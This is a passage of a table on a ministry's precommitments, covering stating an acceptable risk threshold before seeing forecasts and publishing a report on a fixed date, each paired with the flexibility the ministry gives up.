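| Acceptable risk | Makes the ministry state the highest risk it would accept before it sees the forecasts | The ministry's freedom to move the threshold |
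| Publication | Promises to publish the report on a set date, whatever it concludes | The chance to correct a weak report quietly |
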